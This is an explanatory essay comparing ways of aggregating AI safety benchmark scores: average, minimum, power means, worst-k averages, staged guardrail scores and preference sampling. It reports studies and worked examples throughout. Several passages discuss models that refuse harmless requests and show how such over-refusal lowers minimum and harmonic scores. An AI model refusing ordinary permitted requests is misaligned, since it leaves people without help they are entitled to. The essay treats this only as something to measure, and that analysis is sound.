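Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two traits, but they can't firmly choose between two and three. Some of their statistical criteria favour two. The third trait may also partly result from the scoring method. They scored only AdvBench and Health-ORSC by searching responses for matching text, so these two benchmarks might share errors that the others don't have.

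Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a tester who has run one learns little from running the other. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at only 0.01, so a model can easily be strong on one and weak on the other. In that case, rating by the minimum is most likely to give a different result from rating by the average.

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard have correlations of about −0.7 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. For example, a strict model might score 0.95 on refusing harmful requests and 0.40 on answering harmless ones, while a moderate model scores 0.75 and 0.58. The strict model has a slightly higher average (0.675 to 0.665) but a much lower minimum (0.40 to 0.58). Rating models by their minimum across both kinds of test would discourage developers from making them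 refuse far too much or far too little.

That is an attractive property, but it comes from counting over-refusal as one of the categories. If a worst-category rating covered only harms, the strict model would get a better rating however many harmless requests it refused.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to a plain average of all eight benchmarks because overlapping benchmarks get extra weight, as duplicate categories do, and opposing ones partly cancel out. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, a random sample of 25 prompts reproduced the full ranking better, and the rank correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But the reversed average rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so its greater consistency alone is a poor reason to prefer it. The researchers recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

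Their study can't settle whether models' scores in different harm categories are correlated, because it compares whole benchmarks rather than individual categories. HarmBench covers cybercrime, misinformation, chemical and biological harm, and other areas, and SORRY-Bench is a general test of refusals. A high correlation between two such broad benchmarks doesn't show that a model that refuses to help with malware will also refuse to help with a pathogen. To find out, researchers would have to fit the same kind of statistical model to scores for the categories within a benchmark.

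Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, came closer by including AIR-Bench, with 82 models and 5,694 prompts. They estimated a single ability for each model from all of its responses. On every benchmark they studied, the ranking by ability had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by average score. They also selected prompts one at a time, using each model's previous answers to find the most informative next prompt. On AIR-Bench, this cut the number of prompts by 99.9%, to fewer than ten per model, while keeping the correlation with the full ranking above 0.90.

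One general tendency, perhaps caution, seems to account for much of the difference between models on AIR-Bench. If so, the minimum would add less than its supporters hope. But Spagliardi and colleagues were trying to reproduce the ranking by average, and a model could have a serious weakness in one of AIR-Bench's 314 types of risk without moving far in that ranking. Ten prompts would almost certainly miss such a weakness, so a test shortened in this way is of no use for finding a model's worst category.

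### Tasks that need two abilities

Some researchers have found that a model's weakest ability limits what it can do. The best-known example is *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models using a set of prompts called CrossEval. The prompts covered seven abilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, using tools and handling long documents. They also covered seven pairs of these abilities, such as coding with reasoning, with 100 prompts for each ability and each pair. Human experts rated a set of sample answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then graded the tested models using those ratings as a guide, and the researchers converted the results to a scale of 1 to 100.

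In 58 cases, a model's two abilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of them, the model did worse on the combined tasks than on either ability alone. In the other 20, its combined score fell between the two but nearer the weaker.

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 57 on reasoning and 68 on Spanish. It scored 58 on reasoning problems translated into Spanish, so its good Spanish was little help with problems it couldn't solve in English.

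Zhong and colleagues then tried changing one ability at a time by giving two models extra instructions. Instructions about images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image recognition, its weaker ability, by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning by 1.4. Its score on tasks that needed both rose by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning by 2.9 but lowered its image recognition by 1.0 and its combined score by 3.5. Across both models, one ability improved while the other declined in ten cases, and in nine of these the combined score rose or fell with the weaker ability.

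This is better evidence than the comparison of scores because the researchers changed something. But it covers only two models, which the researchers chose because the gaps between their single and combined scores were especially large.

The 38 combined scores that fall below the scores for both individual abilities are harder to interpret. If the weaker ability set the limit, combined scores should be close to the weaker ability's score, but many are far below it. Llama 3.1 405B scored 69 on both coding and long documents, but only 55 on tasks that needed both abilities. Reka Core scored 62 and 61 on the same abilities, and 41 on the combined tasks. Either the combined tasks were harder, although the researchers tried to keep the difficulty the same, or combining two abilities is itself difficult. Both explanations would push combined scores below the stronger ability's score even if the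 weaker ability had no special role.

CrossEval's findings don't transfer directly to harm categories, because its tasks need two abilities at once. A model that reasons well still can't reason about a chart it can't read. Most unsafe prompts, however, involve only one kind of harm. A model can refuse to give out a stranger's address even if it is bad at avoiding racist language.

Prompts that combine two harms may even work the other way. Suppose a user asks a model to find a neighbour's new address and write a racist letter to send there. A model that is weak on privacy but strict about hate speech might refuse the whole request because of the racism, in which case its stronger category would decide the result. If it refused to write the letter but supplied the address, the weaker category would decide the result. Researchers could find out which is more common by writing prompts that combine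 two harms and comparing the scores with those for each harm alone, as CrossEval did for abilities.

### Which ranking better predicts harm

Re-ranking shows which models the two rules place differently, but not which rule is right, because it only compares two summaries of the same scores and uses no evidence from outside the test. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Grok 3's jump to joint second is a useful correction or a fluke of 22 prompts.

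To choose between the two rules, researchers would need to know how much harm each model caused after release. They could rank models at release by both rules and later count unsafe responses in a sample of real conversations, or confirmed incidents per million users. They would also have to account for who uses each model and for what, because a model popular with programmers will produce fewer dangerous medical answers than one popular with patients, whatever its category scores.

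None of the studies described here does this. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that their paper lacks large-scale empirical validation. They cite work by Jacovi and colleagues, which they describe as showing that the least confident step in a chain of reasoning predicts failure better than any average of the steps. That would support using the minimum when each step depends on the one before, but it is weak evidence for doing so with harm categories, which mostly don't depend on each other.

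Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that consequential claims about safety need evidence that scores predict behavior, and that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of this. They say the same about their own shortened tests, because reproducing a benchmark's results with fewer prompts doesn't show that the benchmark predicts what happens when people use the model.

Checking one benchmark against another doesn't work well for safety, though it takes fewer resources. Researchers who measure capability sometimes judge a test by how well its results predict results on other tests of the same skill. Spagliardi and colleagues consider this approach ill-posed for safety benchmarks, because they cover different harms instead of a single shared ability. A privacy test may be excellent even if its results predict nothing about weapons.

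A proper study would also need many models, since only pairs that the two rules rank differently can help show which rule is better. Among the 20 models in the policy-grounded test, the rules rank 29 of the 190 pairs in opposite orders, and more than half of those pairs include Grok 3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AIR-Bench, the rules rank only three pairs in opposite orders, and two of those depend on gaps of 0.01 or 0.02.

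The result would probably also depend on which harm the researchers counted. An average score suits ordinary use, while the lowest category score is better suited to deliberate misuse. If researchers combined both kinds of incident in one total, the average could look like the better measure simply because ordinary users far outnumber deliberate misusers.

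## Rules that lie between the minimum and the average

Several families of rules include the average, the minimum, and many compromises between them, so testers don't have to choose between the average and the minimum. Some leaderboards already use one of these compromises.

### Power means

A power mean raises every category score to a power p, averages the results, and then reverses the power:

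Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₘᵖ) / m)^(1/p)

The power mean of the m category scores sₖ, with exponent p, is their average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the mth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is m divided by the sum of 1/sₖ. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the minimum score.

| p | Model A | Model B | Toxicity gain worth as much to A as 0.01 on privacy |
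|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.015 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.023 |
| −2 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.036 |
| −5 | 0.764 | 0.810 | 0.129 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.620 | 0.800 | No gain is enough |

A leads until p falls to about −2, where B is ahead by 0.0001. The last column shows how much a gain in one harm category is worth relative to the same gain in another. For A, a small gain on privacy is worth (0.95/0.62)^(1−p) times the same gain on toxicity, so a lower p gives its weak category more weight. B's scores are close together, so its ratios stay near one at moderate values of p.

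*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which applies power means to the abilities of AI systems, calls p the "compensability exponent". It recommends values of p between −1 and 1, because the minimum depends only on the weakest ability and even the harmonic mean can fall close to zero when abilities are uneven. A tester who followed this advice would rank A first, since A leads B throughout that range.

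When p is 0 or below, a single zero score makes the whole rating zero. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), on measures of national well-being, warns that rescaling each category from 0 to 1 produces zeros. The AGI measure replaces very low scores with a small positive floor, but the result then depends on the floor. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a geometric mean of 0.29 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.16 with a floor of 0.001.

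Some researchers choose a geometric mean because a single zero makes the whole score zero. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to combine four signals, since an average would still be about 0.68 if one signal were 0 and the others 0.9. It rejects the minimum because one badly calibrated signal could then decide the result. Rating a model by its worst harm category carries the same risk if a judge raises too many false alarms in one category.

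Lonkar proved that a weighted average can favour a system that fails completely in a critical category. The geometric mean avoids that case but offers less protection when the weak score is above zero. A model that scores 0.05 in the critical category and 1.00 in nine others gets 0.74, more than a model that scores 0.70 in all ten.

Power means also stay close to the average when a model is mostly safe. Suppose a model scores 0.90 in one category and 0.999 in 11 others. Its average is 0.991, its geometric and harmonic means are both 0.990, and even the power mean with p = −10 is 0.985. Power means depend on the ratios between safety scores, and 0.90 is about nine-tenths of 0.999, even though the model's unsafe rate in the weak category is 100 times its rate elsewhere.

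Harmonic means are more useful when scores are far apart, as they often are for safety and helpfulness. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) first converts the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests into a compliance rate, so that higher is better for both scores. A strict model with 0.95 on safety and 0.40 on compliance then has a harmonic mean of 0.56, while a moderate one with 0.75 and 0.58 has 0.65, even though the strict model's plain average is slightly higher.

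### Weights that depend on rank

An ordered weighted average sorts a model's scores from best to worst and gives each position a weight. The lowest score gets the last weight, whichever category it comes from:

OWA = w₁s₍₁₎ + w₂s₍₂₎ + … + wₘs₍ₘ₎, where s₍₁₎ is the highest score and the weights add up to 1

Gilda and Gilda summarise the weights with a pessimism parameter:

ρ = 1 − ((m − 1)w₁ + (m − 2)w₂ + … + wₘ₋₁) / (m − 1)

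It equals 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the average and 0 for the maximum. But two rules with the same ρ can rank A and B in opposite orders:

| Weights, from best score to worst | ρ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (minimum) | 1.00 | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 (worst two) | 0.83 | 0.760 | 0.805 |
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (worst three) | 0.67 | 0.817 | 0.807 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.773 | 0.807 |
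| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 (average) | 0.50 | 0.850 | 0.810 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 (trimmed mean) | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.810 |

*Linear, nested, and quadratic ordered measures* (2025) lists the trimmed mean among the ordered weighted averages. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores, so it leaves out the worst category, yet it has the same ρ as the plain average. Testers should therefore publish the weights themselves.

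Alternatively, they can agree on a formula that produces one set of weights for each ρ. *Matrix Aggregation Operators* (2026) describes the usual choice, called maximum entropy, which spreads the weights as evenly as the chosen level of pessimism allows. With four categories and a ρ of 0.67, the weights from best to worst are about 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%. Under these weights, B leads by 0.807 to 0.793.

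Under these rules, the exchange rate between two harms depends on their ranks and not on the size of the gap. With weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, a point gained in the lowest category is worth three points in any other, whether the lowest category trails by 0.01 or by 0.50. (If scores come in fixed steps, weights that rise steeply enough towards the worst score reproduce leximin.)

Those weights are also a blend of two-thirds average and one-third minimum. The expected harm from a mix of ordinary users and misusers has the same form, with the misusers' share of prompts as the weight on the minimum. For A and B, the break-even share of 2/11 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59. A tester who can estimate how much misuse to expect can use that estimate to justify a particular blend, while a power of −2 is harder to justify.

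### Averaging the worst few categories

The average of the worst k categories is the easiest ordered weighted average to explain. It weights the worst k equally and ignores the rest. With k = 2, A's developers could offset a point lost on privacy with a point gained on deception, but improving toxicity or bias would not raise A's score.

Averaging a model's several lowest category scores makes the result less dependent on one unlucky category. If a model's true score is 0.95 in each of 12 categories with 100 prompts each, its lowest measured score is expected to be about 0.914. The expected average is about 0.924 for its three lowest scores and about 0.934 for its six lowest. All three figures are too low, but the bias shrinks as more categories are included.

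Averaging each model's two worst categories also removes some odd results from real rankings. For example, Grok-4 ranked last of the eight AIR-Bench models by average but sixth by minimum. Under this rule it is last again, and the whole ranking matches the ranking by average. However, the test has only four categories, so two of them make up half of it.

In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used worst-k averages to check whether their conclusions depended on plain averaging. Their benchmark, RT-LRM, has nine tasks on truthfulness, ten on safety and eleven on efficiency, meaning whether a model avoids needlessly long reasoning. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were built from. For each dimension, they averaged the scores on the worst one, three and five tasks. They also had experts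 choose three critical tasks per dimension without seeing the results.

| Reasoning models compared with their base models | Mean | Worst 1 | Worst 3 | Worst 5 | Critical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −3.8 | −9.6 | −7.1 | −6.0 | −5.7 |
| Safety | −2.9 | −11.3 | −8.2 | −6.5 | −6.1 |
| Efficiency | −4.5 | −18.7 | −12.4 | −10.1 | −9.5 |

The reasoning models did worse by every measure, but how much worse depends on the rule. The safety gap is almost four times as large for the worst task as for the mean. The exact figures need some caution, because the 12 pairs of models in the main results have an average safety gap of about 4.9 points instead of 2.9.

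The choice of k can greatly affect how models compare. Among five safety tasks, OpenAI's o1 did worst on copyright, where 97% of attacks succeeded, and next worst on self-harm, at 35%. For o3-mini, the two worst rates were 68% on self-harm and 66% on copyright. Judged by the single worst task, o3-mini looks far safer than o1, but the averages of their two worst rates are almost equal, at 66% for o1 and 67% for o3-mini. Each task has only about 35 prompts.

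Chen and colleagues apply worst-k averages only within each dimension, so their method doesn't produce one rating per model. A buyer still has to weigh truthfulness, safety and efficiency against each other. The critical tasks reflect a judgement about which failures matter most, whereas a worst-k average uses whichever tasks have the lowest scores.

### Scores built in several stages

HiveTrace runs a leaderboard of guardrails, which are filters that screen messages for harmful content. A filter can fail by blocking safe messages, at a false-positive rate FPR, or by letting harmful ones through, at a false-negative rate FNR. The final score has three stages:

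1. dataset score = 2(1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) / ((1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR))
2. group score = N / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/S_N), over the N datasets on a topic such as jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training)
3. final score = (G₁ × G₂ × … × G_M)^(1/M), over the M groups

The first stage uses the harmonic mean so that a filter gets no credit for blocking every message. Such a filter catches all the harmful messages but lets no harmless ones through, so it would score 0.5 on an average of the two rates but scores 0 on their harmonic mean.

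HiveTrace overstates the effect of the second stage when it says the weakest dataset defines the group score. Three datasets with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 produce a group score of 0.73, well above the weakest. A low score has even less effect on the geometric mean in the last stage. The formula also requires every group score to be above zero, and HiveTrace doesn't explain what happens to a filter that scores zero in a group. If that group were left out, the filter would get a higher overall score than if it had scored just above zero there. HiveTrace acknowledges that it publishes no confidence intervals or sample sizes, so small differences in rank may mean nothing.

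The security-testing tool garak takes a minimum first and averages afterwards. As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains, the tool sends many kinds of attack, called probes, and uses detectors to decide whether each attack worked. Every combination of probe and detector gets two grades from 1 (awful) to 5 (great). One grade reflects the pass rate and the other a Z-score, or standardised result. The tool keeps the lower grade, so a good relative result can't hide a poor pass rate. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two most important tiers, H₁ and H₂, and combines them:

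overall score = (2H₁ + H₂) / 3

Suppose the first tier has four grades, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and every grade in the second tier is 5. H₁ is 2.5, and the overall score rounds to 3.3. If the first tier instead had 20 grades, all 5 except for a single 1, H₁ would be about 4.2 and the overall score 4.4, so the same failure lowers the overall score much less in a longer test.

garak's developers warn strongly against relying on the overall score instead of the full report, and call doing so a security risk "without exceptions". They also tell users to compare scores only between runs with the same version and configuration of the tool, since a newer version will probably give the same system a lower score.

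A test can also take the worst result for each item before averaging over items. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which presents a tool for gathering evidence under the EU's code of practice on AI, offers this as an alternative to a plain mean. The tool tests each item under several conditions and can keep only the lowest score. This minimum is easier to defend than one across harms because it compares responses to versions of the same item, so a privacy score doesn't have to mean the same as a toxicity score. The average can still hide a group of items with low scores.

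The dashboard then combines the safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses w. At w = 0 the result is the safety score alone. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 60 at w = 0.5. More capable models get lower ratings for the same safety score, which makes sense if their failures can do more damage.

### Distance from a perfect score

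Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, combined safety and capability differently. They ranked 26 models by how close each came to a perfect score on both. With x for safety and y for capability, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

A model that scores 1.00 and 0.60 gets 0.72, while one that scores 0.80 on both gets 0.80, even though their averages are equal. Li and colleagues also considered the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), but rejected it because it doesn't promote balance. It rewards imbalance, giving the uneven model 0.82 and the even one 0.80.

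The distance formula is a power mean of shortfalls instead of scores, with p = 2. It extends easily to harm categories by using the unsafe rates uₖ:

score = 1 − √((u₁² + u₂² + … + uₘ²) / m)

A then gets 0.799 and B gets 0.810. For A, a gain on privacy raises the score 7.6 times as much as the same gain on toxicity, because its unsafe rates are 38% on privacy and 5% on toxicity. This formula also lowers a very safe model's score more for one weak category than the geometric or harmonic mean does. The model with 0.90 in one category and 0.999 in 11 others gets 0.971, compared with about 0.990 from either mean.

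Li and colleagues average each model's results over 57 safety tasks and apply the distance formula only to overall safety and overall capability. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest safety average, 0.90, although it scored 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its hidden instructions. This method gives developers an incentive to balance safety with capability, but not to balance their results across different harms.

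### Counting how often a model comes out best

Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, starts from the fact that users value different things. Steinle works at MITRE, an American research organisation, and calls the method preference sampling. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of category weights that add up to 1.
2. Calculate every model's weighted sum of scores.
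3. Give one win to the model with the highest sum.
4. Repeat many times, and score each model by its share of wins.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one setting, α, for each category. If every α is 1, all possible weightings are equally likely. Raising one category's α gives that category more weight on average, and raising all of them makes the draws vary less around their average. With three categories, settings of 5, 3 and 3 would give the first an average weight of 45%.

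With every α at 1, A beats B in about 77% of draws. B wins only when privacy gets an unusually large weight.

Steinle tested the method on results for 21 models from TrustLLM and eight from DecodingTrust. With no preference between dimensions, GPT-4 won 45% of the draws on TrustLLM, and Llama 2 won 56% on DecodingTrust. GPT-4 won most draws on both benchmarks when he favoured robustness, and Llama 2 did when he favoured privacy. Greater confidence made the result more decisive. Raising privacy's α from 2 to 10 increased Llama 2's share of the TrustLLM draws from 44% to 99%.

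He also compared the method with Pareto optimality, which discards a model only if another beats it on every dimension. Pareto optimality kept 11 of the 21 models on TrustLLM and seven of the eight on DecodingTrust. Even after as many as 100 million draws, only five of those 11 and four of those seven had won. Steinle concludes that the others shouldn't count as trustworthy, since hardly any user would have a reason to choose them.

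This holds only for users who add up weighted scores. Suppose that, on two harms, one model scores 1.00 and 0.20, a second scores 0.20 and 1.00, and a third scores 0.55 on both. For any weights, one of the first two gets at least 0.60, so the third never wins a draw and its share is 0%, even though it has by far the highest minimum. None of the simulated users refuses to let a good score on one harm compensate for a bad score on another.

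Steinle criticises plain averaging because it ignores users' priorities and how sure users are of those priorities. A suitably weighted average can reflect priorities, so that part of his argument is an objection more to equal weights than to averaging. He also finds a share of wins easier to interpret than an average score. Its meaning is clear, but it doesn't show how safe a model is. He concedes that it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one and gives a model no credit for coming second, even if it does so often.

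ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, ranked second on TrustLLM by average score but won 0.0% of the draws, partly because Steinle applied the method twice, first to combine the results within each dimension and then to combine the dimensions. On truthfulness, averaging gave GPT-4 81% and ERNIE 67%, whereas sampling gave them 70% and 16%. If the results within each dimension were averaged instead, ERNIE would come first for a user who cared only about safety and privacy, and equally about both.

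The shares also depend on which other models are in the test. If a developer entered four nearly identical versions of A, they would split A's 77% and get about 19% each, so B would lead with 23%.

### How the rules compare

Most of these compromises require more knowledge about how harms compare than either the minimum, which requires comparable levels, or the average, which requires comparable units. A worst-k average requires both, because the tester has to identify the lowest scores and then add them up. For example, if a tester adds 0.20 to every model's privacy score to allow for hard prompts, A overtakes B on the worst-two average, by 0.86 to 0.81. The geometric mean is an exception, because its ranking doesn't change when a tester multiplies every model's score in one category by the same number.

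The ranking still depends on how the taxonomy divides harms into categories. Splitting A's privacy category into halves that score 0.90 and 0.34 lowers its geometric mean from 0.838 to 0.754, its worst-two average from 0.760 to 0.620 and its distance score from 0.799 to 0.696. B then leads on all three, although A still wins 58% of draws under preference sampling. With a fixed k, splitting a category can never raise a worst-k average, but it can raise a geometric mean, and merging categories can lower one. Merging toxicity and bias, where A does well, would lower A's geometric mean to 0.806 and put B ahead with 0.808.

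| Rule | Splitting a category | Noise | Comparison between harms | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Can raise or lower it | Little bias unless a score is near zero | Proportional changes | Moderate |
| Harmonic mean | Can raise or lower it | More sensitive to scores near zero | Levels and units | Moderate |
| Ordered weighted average | Depends on the weights | Too low if the weights favour the worst scores | Levels and units | Hard, except for simple weights |
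| Worst-k average | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged | Too low, but less so than the minimum | Levels and units | Easy |
| Distance from a perfect score | Can raise or lower it | Slightly too low | Levels and units | Moderate |
| Scores built in stages | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage | Levels and units in most designs | Hard |
| Preference sampling | Gives that harm more total weight | Can change the winner of close draws | Units | Easy to state, hard to check |
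| All scores, with minimum and average | Visible to the reader | Visible if intervals are included | None for the scores themselves | Easy, but longer |

### Publishing all the scores

Testers can avoid choosing a compromise by publishing every category score alongside the average and the minimum. They would list privacy as A's lowest-scoring category and note that B's categories are nearly tied. If one model leads on both the average and the minimum, it also leads on every weighted average of the two. If the two measures rank the models differently, as they did for the top models on HELM Lite, the buyer can look at the categories responsible.

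Steinle objects that comparing more than three or four models one characteristic at a time is extremely difficult. This is a fair objection to a table of 12 harms and 50 models, but it is weaker once a buyer has used the two summary numbers to narrow the list to a few candidates.

The two numbers aren't enough without the full scores. These are the three strongest models in the DecodingTrust results that Steinle used, all from 2023:

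| Model | Average | Minimum | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74.7 | 40.6 (machine ethics) | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 47.0 (toxicity) | 51.9 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 41.0 (toxicity) | 52.4 |

A different model ranks first under each rule. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on both the average and the minimum, but GPT-4's only score below 63 is on toxicity, while GPT-3.5 also scores poorly on adversarial robustness, at 56.7. A buyer who already filters toxic language might reasonably prefer GPT-4, but would need the individual scores to see why.
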